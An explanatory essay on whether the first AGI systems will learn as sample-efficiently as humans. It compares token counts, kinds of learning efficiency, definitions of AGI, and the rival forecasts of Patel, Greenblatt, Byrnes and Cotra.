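# Whether the first AGI systems will be as sample efficient as the human brain

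## What sample efficiency is and what the question asks

Sample efficiency, also called data efficiency, measures how little data or experience a person, animal or machine needs to reach a given level of skill. Children become fluent in a first language after hearing tens of millions of words, while the large language models behind today's chatbots learn from tens of trillions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, AI that matches people across the full range of mental work. AI researchers disagree about whether the first AGI systems will learn from as little data as a person does or still need far more. Some of that disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it comes from people using "sample efficiency" and "AGI" to mean different things.

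### How a language model learns

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function, that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide from a US congressional commission on China, gives the example of "unbelievable", which splits into "un", "believe" and "able". The network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Most are weights, which set how strongly one part of the network affects another, and people in the field often use the two words interchangeably.

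Training starts from random weights. In pretraining, the network works through a huge body of text, guessing each next token, and after every batch of guesses the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right tokens more likely. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of the particular work they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a judge or an automatic check scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, but one common method has the model try each task hundreds to thousands of times, according to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website.

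A trained model can also learn without any change to its weights. Given the manual for an unfamiliar programming tool, it can often use the tool correctly for the rest of the session, because its output depends on the text in its context. What it learned doesn't carry over to later sessions unless someone has saved notes.

### Skill against data

A plot of skill against practice or data is a learning curve. Sample efficiency is a reading taken from that curve at one height. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) gives the formal version:

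$$\text{sample efficiency}(\text{task}, \text{score}, \text{algorithm}) = \frac{1}{\text{samples the algorithm needs for that score on that task}}$$

A learner has a separate sample efficiency for each task and each score on that task. The claim that people are a million times more sample efficient than machines doesn't specify a task or a score.

One ratio is not enough to compare learners' sample efficiency, because learning curves differ in shape as well as in how far they stretch along the data axis. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, reviewed the evidence and found power laws, exponentials and some curves on which more data makes performance worse, with no universal model. The curves of children and language models also seem to differ in shape. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) compared children with small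 networks trained on up to 24 million words and found accelerating returns only in the children. If one curve bends upward and the other does not, the ratio between them depends on the child's age when we measure it.

But the shape of a learning curve is poor evidence about the learner's inner workings. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, argues that the shape mostly reflects how often different situations occur, with equally common situations producing an exponential curve and a long tail of rare ones producing a power law.

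The starting point matters as much as the target. A learner's prior is what it already assumes or knows before it meets the data in question. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie held in 1935, as Novikov recounts, that no general learning curve exists because everything depends on prior experience. Novikov's simplest model makes the effect easy to compute. A learner meets 1,000 equally common situations at random and masters each one the first time it comes up. After $t$ encounters it can handle a share of about $1 - e^{-t/1000}$ of them. Suppose a second learner follows exactly the same rule but knows 900 of the 1,000 at the outset. To reach 91 percent, the beginner needs about 2,400 encounters and the experienced learner about 105, a ratio of 23. To reach 99 percent they need about 4,600 and 2,300, a ratio of 2. Someone who saw only these ratios could report a huge gap in learning ability or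 a small one, and there is none. (The model leaves out any transfer from one situation to another, as Novikov concedes, so it cannot explain why people learn quickly. It does show that a head start can pass for a better learning algorithm.)

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about neural networks. A single design can look very inefficient when it starts from random weights and very efficient when it adapts from a strong base.

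### Three kinds of sample efficiency

Learners have such different starting points that it helps to distinguish kinds of sample efficiency by what they begin with and what changes as they learn.

Pretraining efficiency is how little data an untrained network needs to reach a given level of general ability. The closest human equivalent is early childhood. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) cites studies in which children process syntax much as adults do by age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words. By contrast, DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The comparison is imperfect because evolution has shaped a newborn's brain, and nothing comparable has shaped an untrained network's random weights.

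Adaptation efficiency is how little new data a trained model needs to gain a further skill by changing its weights. A teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice is adapting a brain that has had some 16 years of experience with moving objects. Similarly, a language model that already writes well may have to learn to turn old documents into polished Word files. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that each such skill requires hundreds of human experts or more to write sample answers and scoring guides. The essay bases this estimate on data companies' job listings and gives no systematic count, so it indicates only the rough scale.

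In-session efficiency is how little experience a trained model needs to master a new task within one session, with its weights fixed. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, tests this directly. Members of the public got through about nine of the games in a 90-minute sitting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, in its best setup, used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. In-session efficiency applies to people only by analogy, because their synapses, unlike the model's weights, keep changing during the sitting.

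A system can therefore be far less sample efficient than people in pretraining but more efficient within a session. Many arguments about the gap go wrong because they mix these kinds of efficiency. For example, the teenager's 20 hours of driving practice measure only adaptation, so comparing them with all the data a self-driving system has ever trained on leaves out everything the teenager learned beforehand.

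### The headline comparison

Most discussions start by comparing how many words a person takes in with how many tokens a model is pretrained on. *The data black hole at the center of AI* assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day, that makes 11.7 million words a year, or 210 million over 18 years, which the essay rounds to 200 million tokens. (An English word averages about 1.3 tokens, so 270 million would be closer, but the estimate is too rough for that to matter.) The essay puts the pretraining data for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. That is 100,000 times the human figure at 20 trillion tokens and a million times at 200 trillion.

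The essay's summary, "close to a million fold", is thus at the top of the range. The figures for openly released models in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* point to the lower end. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, a ratio of 74,000, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion, a ratio of 200,000. Estimates of human exposure are just as uncertain. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, estimates that a child encounters between 10 million and 100 million words by adolescence, while *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses 350 million for the average person of college age. Saldaña Ulloa treats any such comparison as accurate to an order of magnitude at best, which seems right.

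A bigger problem is that the headline ratio compares what the two learners took in without holding skill constant. It would equal a ratio of sample efficiencies only if the model and the 18-year-old had ended up with the same abilities, and they have not. The model has a working knowledge of law, medicine and dozens of programming languages that no 18-year-old has, and it may still lack things that any 18-year-old can do. The ratio therefore doesn't show how many tokens a model would need to learn only the abilities of one ordinary adult. The count also leaves out everything a child sees and touches. *Baby Scale* (2026), which trains small models on recordings of what individual children heard, attributes the "data gap" to several likely causes, including the networks' design, how they train and the kind of data they get.

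Still, these doubts would together have to account for a factor of 100,000 to eliminate the gap, and whether they can is one of the main disagreements between the rival views.

### Compute and energy are separate matters

Compute efficiency is how much skill a system gains per unit of computation, and energy efficiency is how much it gains per unit of energy. Either can change without a matching change in sample efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the training compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and that most of the gain may come from better data. If so, the fall in compute is weak evidence that learning algorithms now learn more from each example, because training on better text saves compute even if the algorithm stays the same.

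The brain runs on about 20 watts. A live conversation with a model such as ChatGPT takes at least 100 times that power, according to The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*. ARC Prize calculated that the electricity to power a player's brain during one puzzle game would cost less than a tenth of a cent, while GPT-6 Astra's best run through the benchmark cost about $19,000. Much of that sum pays for things other than power, but a model that needs fewer moves than a person can still be very expensive per move.

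### Two definitions of AGI

Whether there is anything to forecast depends on what "AGI" means. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) traces two ideas of intelligence through the history of AI, using definitions from two of the field's founders. In 1968, Marvin Minsky defined AI by the tasks a machine can perform. John McCarthy was concerned with tasks the machine had never seen and nobody had prepared it for. Chollet sided with McCarthy, because developers can give a machine skill at almost any task through unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. A strong human chess player must be good at learning, since nobody is born knowing the game, but a strong chess program may owe its skill entirely to the people who built it.

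Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In outline, the measure is an average over many tasks of

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Skill is the average score that the trained system's solution earns on the task. The other terms are defined by the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program that the system already has when it starts. Experience is the relevant, new information it receives while learning, so a raw token count only roughly measures it. Generalization difficulty is the share of the program that is in neither the starting system nor the simplest solution to the training examples. No procedure can find the shortest program for every task, and Chollet offered the formula as a guide for designing tests.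 *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that this kind of efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests that grew out of Chollet's paper, applies the idea to AGI, defining it as the ability to pick up any skill that a person can, and to do so "as efficiently as a human can". Under this learning-based definition, the first AGI will be as sample efficient as a person, so only its date is left to predict. A system that was less efficient would not count as AGI, however much of the world's work it did.

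AGI by output is a system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, regardless of how it acquired the ability. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) uses a milestone of this type for AI research: the point at which an AI company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Forethought expects that those systems will still need much more data than a person to learn a new skill. Whether that is right depends on how AI develops, since the definition of AGI by output doesn't require any particular level of sample efficiency.

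Even AGI by output requires some ability to learn. Lawyers get cases unlike any before, and programmers join projects with private code, so a system that couldn't handle new material would fail at much of ordinary work. Such a system therefore needs at least a minimum level of either in-session efficiency or adaptation efficiency. This requirement doesn't limit how much data pretraining may use, which is where forecasts differ most.

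One view is that the first AGI will still need far more data than a person, and that developers will willingly supply it because a skill that a model learns once can be used in billions of sessions. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that language models will never become AGI, and that AGI will instead learn in a different, brain-like way that would let a single design work out new skills for itself, as people do. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the gap between models and people comes from unequal comparisons, and that developers can close most of the rest with familiar methods, usually by using more compute.

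## The view that the first AGI will still need far more data than a person

On this view, AI companies will teach their models one kind of work after another, using far more data than any person could get through, until they reach AGI by output. Human sample efficiency will come later, if it comes at all. Dwarkesh Patel set out most of the argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026). He presents it largely as the bet that the AI companies are making. He thinks the bet is sound for common office work but doubts that it will work for everything else.

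### More data for more skills

Patel argues that models have improved in recent years mostly because developers gave them more and better data, covering more kinds of work. He sees little sign that training needs fewer examples than it used to. As indirect evidence, he cites an Epoch AI estimate that openly released models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A company that is behind can copy data by putting questions to a rival's public model and training on the answers, but this doesn't reveal the rival's training settings or design tricks. Patel argues that if such tricks were the main source of progress, catching up should take longer than it does. This evidence is only suggestive, because tricks also spread when researchers change employers and read each other's papers.

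Even a model that has read much of the internet needs a lot of data for each further skill, partly because reinforcement learning can only build on attempts that succeed. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of legal filing right once in 10,000 attempts. In 1,000 attempts, it has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding even once. If experts first write enough worked examples to raise its success rate to one in 20, it will have about 50 successes to learn from in the same number of attempts. Patel says this is why companies need huge numbers of worked examples from experts in every field.

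Each attempt also yields little information. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, a pass-or-fail result carries, on average,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This peaks at one bit, a coin toss's worth, when the model succeeds half the time, and falls to 0.08 bits at a success rate of 1 percent. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers long tasks on which an attempt takes more than a million tokens of output, which makes less than one bit per million tokens. In pretraining, by contrast, the model gets a correction at every token. Oxford AIGI puts the information gained per unit of computation in reinforcement learning at something like a millionth of that in pretraining. Bits aren't all equally useful, though. Patel's follow-up essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, suggests that learning so little per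 attempt may even help, because the update changes only what mattered for the result and leaves the model's other knowledge alone.

All of this concerns adaptation efficiency, and it is expensive. Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but developers have to build most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch, as the research firm SemiAnalysis points out. Mercor, which supplies such tasks, hires lawyers, doctors and other professionals to write and grade training material. *The AI "data factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), in which the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi relays The Information's reporting, puts Mercor's revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from companies that build AI models. Roughly two thirds of revenue goes to the professionals. At a guessed rate of $100 an hour, that would buy about four million hours of expert time in six months,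 from a single supplier. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Mercor's chief executive, Foody, expects demand for specialised knowledge to keep growing as models become more capable. Foody sells that knowledge, which is a reason to trust the forecast less, but investors have just put $750 million into the company at a valuation of $20 billion.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that Patel gives the experts too much credit. In an August 2026 debate with Patel, *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Greenblatt guessed that AI companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data, and that taking away the last two doublings of expert-written data wouldn't make a huge difference. He thinks training tasks are better than they were in 2024 mainly because developers know better which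 ones to build, and because AI systems do much of the building. Patel replied that oil is only 1.5 percent of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. This is a fair argument that companies couldn't do without experts altogether, but it doesn't address Greenblatt's claim that they could manage with fewer. Both men explain recent progress without assuming that a model can learn a skill from as little practice as a person does.

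### Paying once for many copies

Companies can afford this waste because they train a model once and then run many copies of it. Patel imagines a person who had to read every public code repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that education, because it would outlast the student's career and produce only one programmer, who could work on one project at a time.

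Take a skill that costs a person 1,000 hours of practice and a model 1,000,000 hours. On this skill the model is a thousand times less sample efficient than the person. But if 100,000 copies use the skill, the cost is

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \text{ hours}}{100{,}000 \text{ copies}} = 10 \text{ hours per copy,}$$

against 1,000 hours for each additional person. The break-even point is 1,000 copies. These numbers are invented, and an hour of a model's practice doesn't cost the same as an hour of a person's. Still, the extra data is a fixed cost, so enough copies can absorb almost any ratio. Time need not be an obstacle either: a company that runs 10,000 practice sessions side by side gets through a million hours in about four days.

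Some experience has to come from people, and for a common job there is plenty of it. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in one occupation recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months, which would give about 300 years of experience. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is some 600,000 hours, not far short of the million in the example. (Forethought's four months assume that everyone cooperates, and it has doubts about whether firms would share their data.)

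Patel accepts this reasoning for much of white-collar work. Programmers, analysts and accountants spend a lot of their time on tasks that thousands of other people do in much the same way. Developers can add such tasks to the training distribution, the range of situations the model has practised on. The AI companies' revenue suggests that customers value the result.

It is hard to tell from outside how much of the economy companies have covered with training data so far. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts AI tests rather than training data, and finds that 208 of 923 US occupations have at least one task with five or more test prompts. By that standard, the tests cover 29 of 36 computing and mathematics occupations but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations, and none in six of the 22 job families. Companies may well train on work that none of these tests covers,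 so the map is at best a hint about where they started.

### The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers using very similar formulas. There are fast methods for computing the determinant. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the proofs establish that, over ordinary numbers, no method can compute the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. A day later, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls the two big open problems in optimization. One solution is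 a new kind of fast algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under linear constraints.

At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a 60-year-old mathematician has taken in about 700 million words. Frontier models pretrain on at least tens of trillions of tokens. The models behind these proofs had therefore probably seen more than 10,000 times as much text as any of the people who had tried the same problems. This would be wrong only if pretraining efficiency had improved by a similar factor within a few months, which would be astonishing. So, in at least one field, AI did not need human-level pretraining efficiency to produce research at the highest level.

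Mathematics suits AI training unusually well. A program can check a proof, a model can attempt the same problem thousands of times, and a theorem doesn't go out of date. In the August debate, Patel could still say that AI had found impressive specific results, such as counterexamples, but no new theory on the level of group theory. Greenblatt answered that AI had produced small new ideas, and that founding group theory was among the greatest feats in mathematics. A proof of VP ≠ VNP and a new algorithm for linear programming go well beyond counterexamples, though both answer questions that people had already posed. These results show that a very inefficient learner can do superb work where practice is unlimited, but much of the economy doesn't offer unlimited practice.

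### Rare, local and fast-changing work

Dividing the training data among a model's copies no longer favors the model when few copies need the skill. Suppose that only 50 people in the world do a certain job. The model's million hours of data, divided among 50 copies, come to 20,000 hours each, 20 times what a person needs. Fifty people working 2,000 hours a year each produce 100,000 hours of experience a year, so a company that recorded all of it would need ten years to collect a million hours. If the job changes every two years, the company would never have enough current data to train the model.

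In the follow-up essay, Patel argues that experience must also be repeatable. He uses this to explain why AI had been so slow to learn to use ordinary websites and office programs, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. A thousand copies of a model can each work on an identical copy of a code base, but they can't all practise the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitation websites, though this takes a lot of labour. Patel sees no equivalent for winning a court case, running an election campaign or building a business. Each takes months or years and happens only once, so nobody can rerun it with one decision changed to see what difference that decision made.

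A person also picks up local knowledge, such as how a particular organisation fits together and what usually goes wrong there. They learn this from a few months on the job, which is far too little material for current methods of changing a model's weights. Patel notes that when companies do update a model from live use, they use everybody's data to teach it the same thing. The code editor Cursor, for example, trains its autocomplete to predict which edits users will accept, using more than 400 million requests a day.

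Even AI research has this problem at its leading edge. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the network design most of them use, from millions of tutorials, forum answers and code bases. A technique invented last month has none of these, so Forethought expects models to handle it less well.

Patel considers the share of such work a question about jobs more than about AI. He counts software engineering among the jobs that continually raise problems far from the training data, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. Wiblin (2026) lists the gap between clean tasks and messy real-world ones among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. According to Patel, the companies plan to handle the remaining messy tasks by automating AI research first and having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency.

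### A general system that learns deep skills slowly

Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, accepts that models may remain sample inefficient but expects AGI regardless. He thinks it will probably arrive at some point as language models grow from ten trillion parameters towards a quadrillion. This would depend mainly on reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which lets models learn usefully despite their inefficiency everywhere else. Without a further breakthrough, this would be "a hobbled kind of AGI that's slow at learning deep skills", so it would not lead quickly to superintelligence. Nesov adds that the breakthrough could come at any time and reach the largest models within a year.

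Greenblatt's estimates about code illustrate the difference between shallow and deep learning within a session. He thinks that in an hour a model can understand a complicated code base about as well as a person who has spent a few weeks on it, but that its understanding then levels off well short of that of someone with two years' experience. Anthropic's older Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet perhaps reached the level of a person who had spent a day on the code. These are one expert's impressions, not measurements.

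Greenblatt expects AI systems to avoid much of the problem by building their own training data. When a model lacks a skill, AI systems would write practice tasks and scoring rules for it, using any existing records, and would turn real projects into more tasks once the results were known. Developers would also train models on many unfamiliar situations that require fast learning, so that a model sent to the chipmaker TSMC could learn the engineering there. Models trained on practice tasks would still need as much data to adapt, though AI systems would supply it, whereas training models to learn fast would make them more sample efficient within a session. An earlier Redwood Research post was less hopeful about the practice tasks, arguing that AI systems would struggle to build good ones mostly on their own and that there was no strong sign of this changing very soon.

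Patel doubts that practice inside a data centre will teach a model to persuade a president or run Google. Greenblatt expects it to help, and thinks it may not matter if it doesn't, because AI that was very good at designing chips, factories and robots could transform the world without being much good at politics. He may be right, but a system with such large gaps would still fall short of AGI by output.

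### Whether the headline ratio measures the wrong learning

The optimists in Patel's follow-up essay object that the data ratio, up to a million to one, is about the wrong learning process. They argue that pretraining happens only once, while users care about how well the finished model learns within a session, which keeps improving. If six months of work could fit into its context, they say, the model might not need to change its weights on the job.

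As an attack on the idea that today's models can't learn anything quickly, this works. Against the forecast of an inefficient first AGI it has much less force, since that forecast already assumes that a wasteful pretraining run can produce a capable model. Nor does it explain the cost of adaptation. An educated adult doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, Patel observes, but even a pretrained model needs something of the kind. (He has separate arguments that neither evolution's head start nor larger models would account for the gap.)

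Keeping everything in the context also takes a lot of memory. Patel works through the figures for Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion 16-bit parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its weights therefore have about 0.075 bits of storage per training token. During a session, the model's working memory grows by 320 kilobytes per token, about 35 million times as much. At that rate, ten million tokens of mail, documents and code would take up 3.2 terabytes for a single user. Newer designs can store the context more compactly, so the problem may shrink.

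### What the view predicts

If the view is right, the first system that can do nearly all cognitive work would be pretrained on at least tens of trillions of tokens, and its developers would still buy or generate thousands of examples for each new skill. AI would take over work that is common, repeatable and easy to check well before work that is rare or local. New abilities would come mostly from new versions of a model, and only slightly from what a model learns in use.

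Forethought makes a similar forecast for AI research. It expects the first systems that match human researchers to make up for poor sample efficiency by being faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable. It is less confident in this forecast if those systems are a decade away and a new approach to AI arrives first.

A model that matched the best systems after training on one person's lifetime of text would refute the view, if it appeared before AI had taken over most cognitive work. The view would also look doubtful if companies kept spending heavily on data for years and people still did the messy jobs, because that would suggest that general competence requires the sample efficiency that AI lacks.

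## The view that AGI will need a brain-like way of learning

Some researchers expect AGI to come from a new learning algorithm, close enough to the brain's that the system will need about as little experience as a person from the start. Steven Byrnes has developed this view in the most detail, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) and several related essays.

### An algorithm nobody has found

The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Byrnes thinks it starts out as a fairly uniform learning algorithm with random settings. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. If one of them were correct and complete, Byrnes argues, somebody could turn it into a program that did everything the cortex does, but so far the simulations are only toy models.

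Byrnes has another argument for readers who doubt this account of the cortex. The instructions for building a whole brain fit in the human genome, which is small, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah. He concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models don't have.

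Byrnes's test for AGI is whether a system could write a business plan, found a company and take it to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help. The test measures output, but his reason for thinking that language models will fail it is about learning, specifically adaptation efficiency. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* he imagines an AI that has to run a restaurant. People who expect language models to become AGI usually describe a research project that would collect emails and files from many successful restaurateurs, fine-tune a model on them, and perhaps build a simulated restaurant for practice. No human owner learned to run a restaurant that way. Another commenter saw no real difference, since either process ends with an AI that can run a restaurant. Byrnes answered that collecting the data is often slow or expensive, and sometimes impossible because the data doesn't exist.

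### Why imitation might not be enough

Byrnes argues that language models get almost all their power from imitating human text, which quickly gives them what people already know but no clear way to go beyond it. Brains can learn without examples to imitate, since children who grow up without exposure to a grammatical language create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model that started from random weights and saw no grammatical text would never produce any. A commenter objected that untrained networks in a shared simulated world did invent signals with interpretable meanings in a 2017 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel. But those networks learned from reward, not by imitating text, so the experiment fits Byrnes's distinction quite well.

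Byrnes makes a narrower point in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). His example is a model with fixed weights that has to imitate someone who spends a year learning a new field. To predict what that person would write at the end of the year, the model would have to learn the field too, entirely within its context. In the post's comments, Byrnes says this would require something far outside anything the model can represent, however long its context. If developers added a program that kept gathering data and updating the weights, the learning would come from that program and not from imitation. He warns readers not to conclude that language models can't reach superintelligence.

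The optimists in Patel's follow-up essay expect AI to rely on context instead. *Prosaic Continual Learning* also relies on context, combined with a good memory, but describes its training method as an untested sketch.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher, doubts that frozen weights are the main problem. He thinks more training gives a model more partial concepts, but inefficiently, and mostly ones that were already in the data. Even a model that never stopped training would not, in his view, be able to do as people do and quickly pick up an analogy, or create a new concept and rework its old ones around it. He treats sample efficiency as a side issue. He would find it very strange if somebody matched GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, using only ten times as much text as a well-read person reads in 50 years. That would probably make him expect AGI somewhat sooner, but a model that created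 interesting new concepts would change his mind much more.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in a November 2025 interview that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Most people would expect a better career from a student who does well after 100 hours. Sutskever doubts that evolution explains the whole difference, because people also quickly learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared them. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to 20 years away. He has a stake in there being a better method, because his company depends on finding one, but he also helped to build the current one.

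### What human sample efficiency supports

Byrnes's forecast depends on four claims, and the fact that people learn from little data supports some of them much better than others.

| Claim | Support from human sample efficiency |
|---|---|
| A much better learning algorithm than today's exists. | Strong, unless people's quick learning comes mainly from a head start or a larger network. |
| The algorithm is simple enough for researchers to find. | None. Byrnes relies on the small genome and the uniform cortex. |
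| Language models will never become AGI. | Weak. A wasteful learner might get there with enough data. |
| Training the new system will take little compute. | Partial. It limits how much experience the system needs, but not how much calculation each second of experience takes. |

The claim about language models matters most for what the first AGI will be like, but Byrnes doesn't defend it in *Foom & Doom 1*. He says that he believes it and that everyone will probably find out quite soon.

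### One childhood as a training run

The idea of estimating AGI's training compute from a human childhood comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of Ajeya Cotra's estimates, the lifetime anchor, takes the brain's calculations from birth to adulthood, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives as age 32, or about a billion seconds. If the brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations a second, the total is

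$$10^{15}\ \text{operations per second} \times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds} = 10^{24}\ \text{operations.}$$

Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because things people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. After she ruled out the lowest amounts, the median came to about $10^{28}$, according to the French AI safety centre CeSIA. She gave this anchor a weight of only 5 percent.

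Cotra put more weight on anchors that assume a network about as powerful as the brain, but with the sample efficiency of existing neural networks. These gave medians between $10^{31}$ and $10^{38}$ operations. She expected such a model to run at about $10^{16}$ operations a second, so even the low end corresponds to around $10^{15}$ seconds of experience, or 30 million years. That is a million times as long as the childhood in the lifetime anchor. The two kinds of estimate differ mostly in the pretraining efficiency they assume.

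*Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), Byrnes's reply, quotes Cotra's reasons for distrusting the low figure. For neural networks, the figure would most likely be right if a model could do at least a thousand times less computation per second than the brain and learn from examples only one to ten seconds long. She thought the small model was quite unlikely and the short examples somewhat unlikely. The low figure also implied a good chance that some company could already have trained transformative AI. The largest training run of 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar, had used about $10^{23}$ operations, and plenty of firms could have paid for more, but none had produced transformative AI.

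Byrnes assumed, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm fundamentally unlike deep neural networks, that people could understand this algorithm, and that they would eventually find it. If so, we can't learn anything about it from the scaling laws of neural networks, and no company could have run it in 2019, because nobody knew what it was. A brain-like algorithm would presumably need about as much data as a brain.

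He also thought the factor of 1,000 counted the same inefficiency twice. On the hardware of the time, $10^{15}$ operations a second would draw perhaps 200 kilowatts, already 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. If anything, the factor should be well below one, since engineers who understood the brain's method could run it directly instead of simulating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator.

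The reply works if its assumptions hold, but Cotra had more or less explicitly rejected them, and Byrnes offered no evidence for them in the essay. Later events fit his account in one respect. GPT-4 used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, 20 times the unadjusted lifetime figure, and was not AGI. If a childhood's worth of compute is enough for AGI, GPT-4 lacked something other than compute.

### One gaming GPU

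Byrnes derives his own hardware estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). The brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second. At one operation per signal, that makes $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ operations a second. Byrnes regards the upper figure as very conservative, because running the brain's method directly might reduce the requirement by another factor of 100. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, can perform $8.3 \times 10^{13}$ operations a second. He gave a 75 percent chance that one such PC could run a human-level AGI at human speed, once researchers had spent a few years improving the algorithm.

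Sample efficiency affects how much computation training takes. A person's brain does about 20 times as much computation between birth and becoming a competent engineer at 20 as it does in one further year of engineering. Byrnes cites an estimate, apparently extrapolated from language models, that the equivalent ratio for AI is several hundred million. A system that learned as quickly as a person would therefore need only about 20 times as much computation to train as to run for a year.

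In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that training from scratch would take at least 1,000 times less compute than GPT-4 did, so at most $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. At its rated speed, one RTX 4090 would take more than seven years to do this. His guess of "many months" on a single card therefore requires either an algorithm that needs fewer operations or faster, less precise arithmetic. He expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips instead and finish in a couple of weeks.

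The estimate has other weak points. A comment on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* notes that graphics cards reach their top speed only when multiplying dense tables of numbers, whereas few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment. Byrnes first thought that an adult brain stores no more than about ten gigabytes. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised 9,000 books. That could be more than the card holds, though he kept his headline estimate. Jacob Cannell, another writer on the subject, thinks training would take around 1,000 such cards, mainly for their memory. That is still far fewer than the data centres that train language models use, so the forecast doesn't depend much on who is right. But even an accurate estimate of the brain's computation wouldn't make the algorithm easier to find.

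### The same premise and a distant AGI

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, agrees with Byrnes that general intelligence means learning quickly from little data and that language models can't do this. Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, which played itself for 60,000 years of game time to reach the top league. That is about 2,500 times the 23 years of practice a person would get by playing StarCraft 16 hours a day from birth to age 35. Part of this ratio reflects the person's head start, because AlphaStar had first studied a large set of human games but had no experience outside StarCraft. Bouchard adds that for many skills the missing data can't be supplied. For example, hardly any recordings of psychotherapy sessions exist because of privacy.

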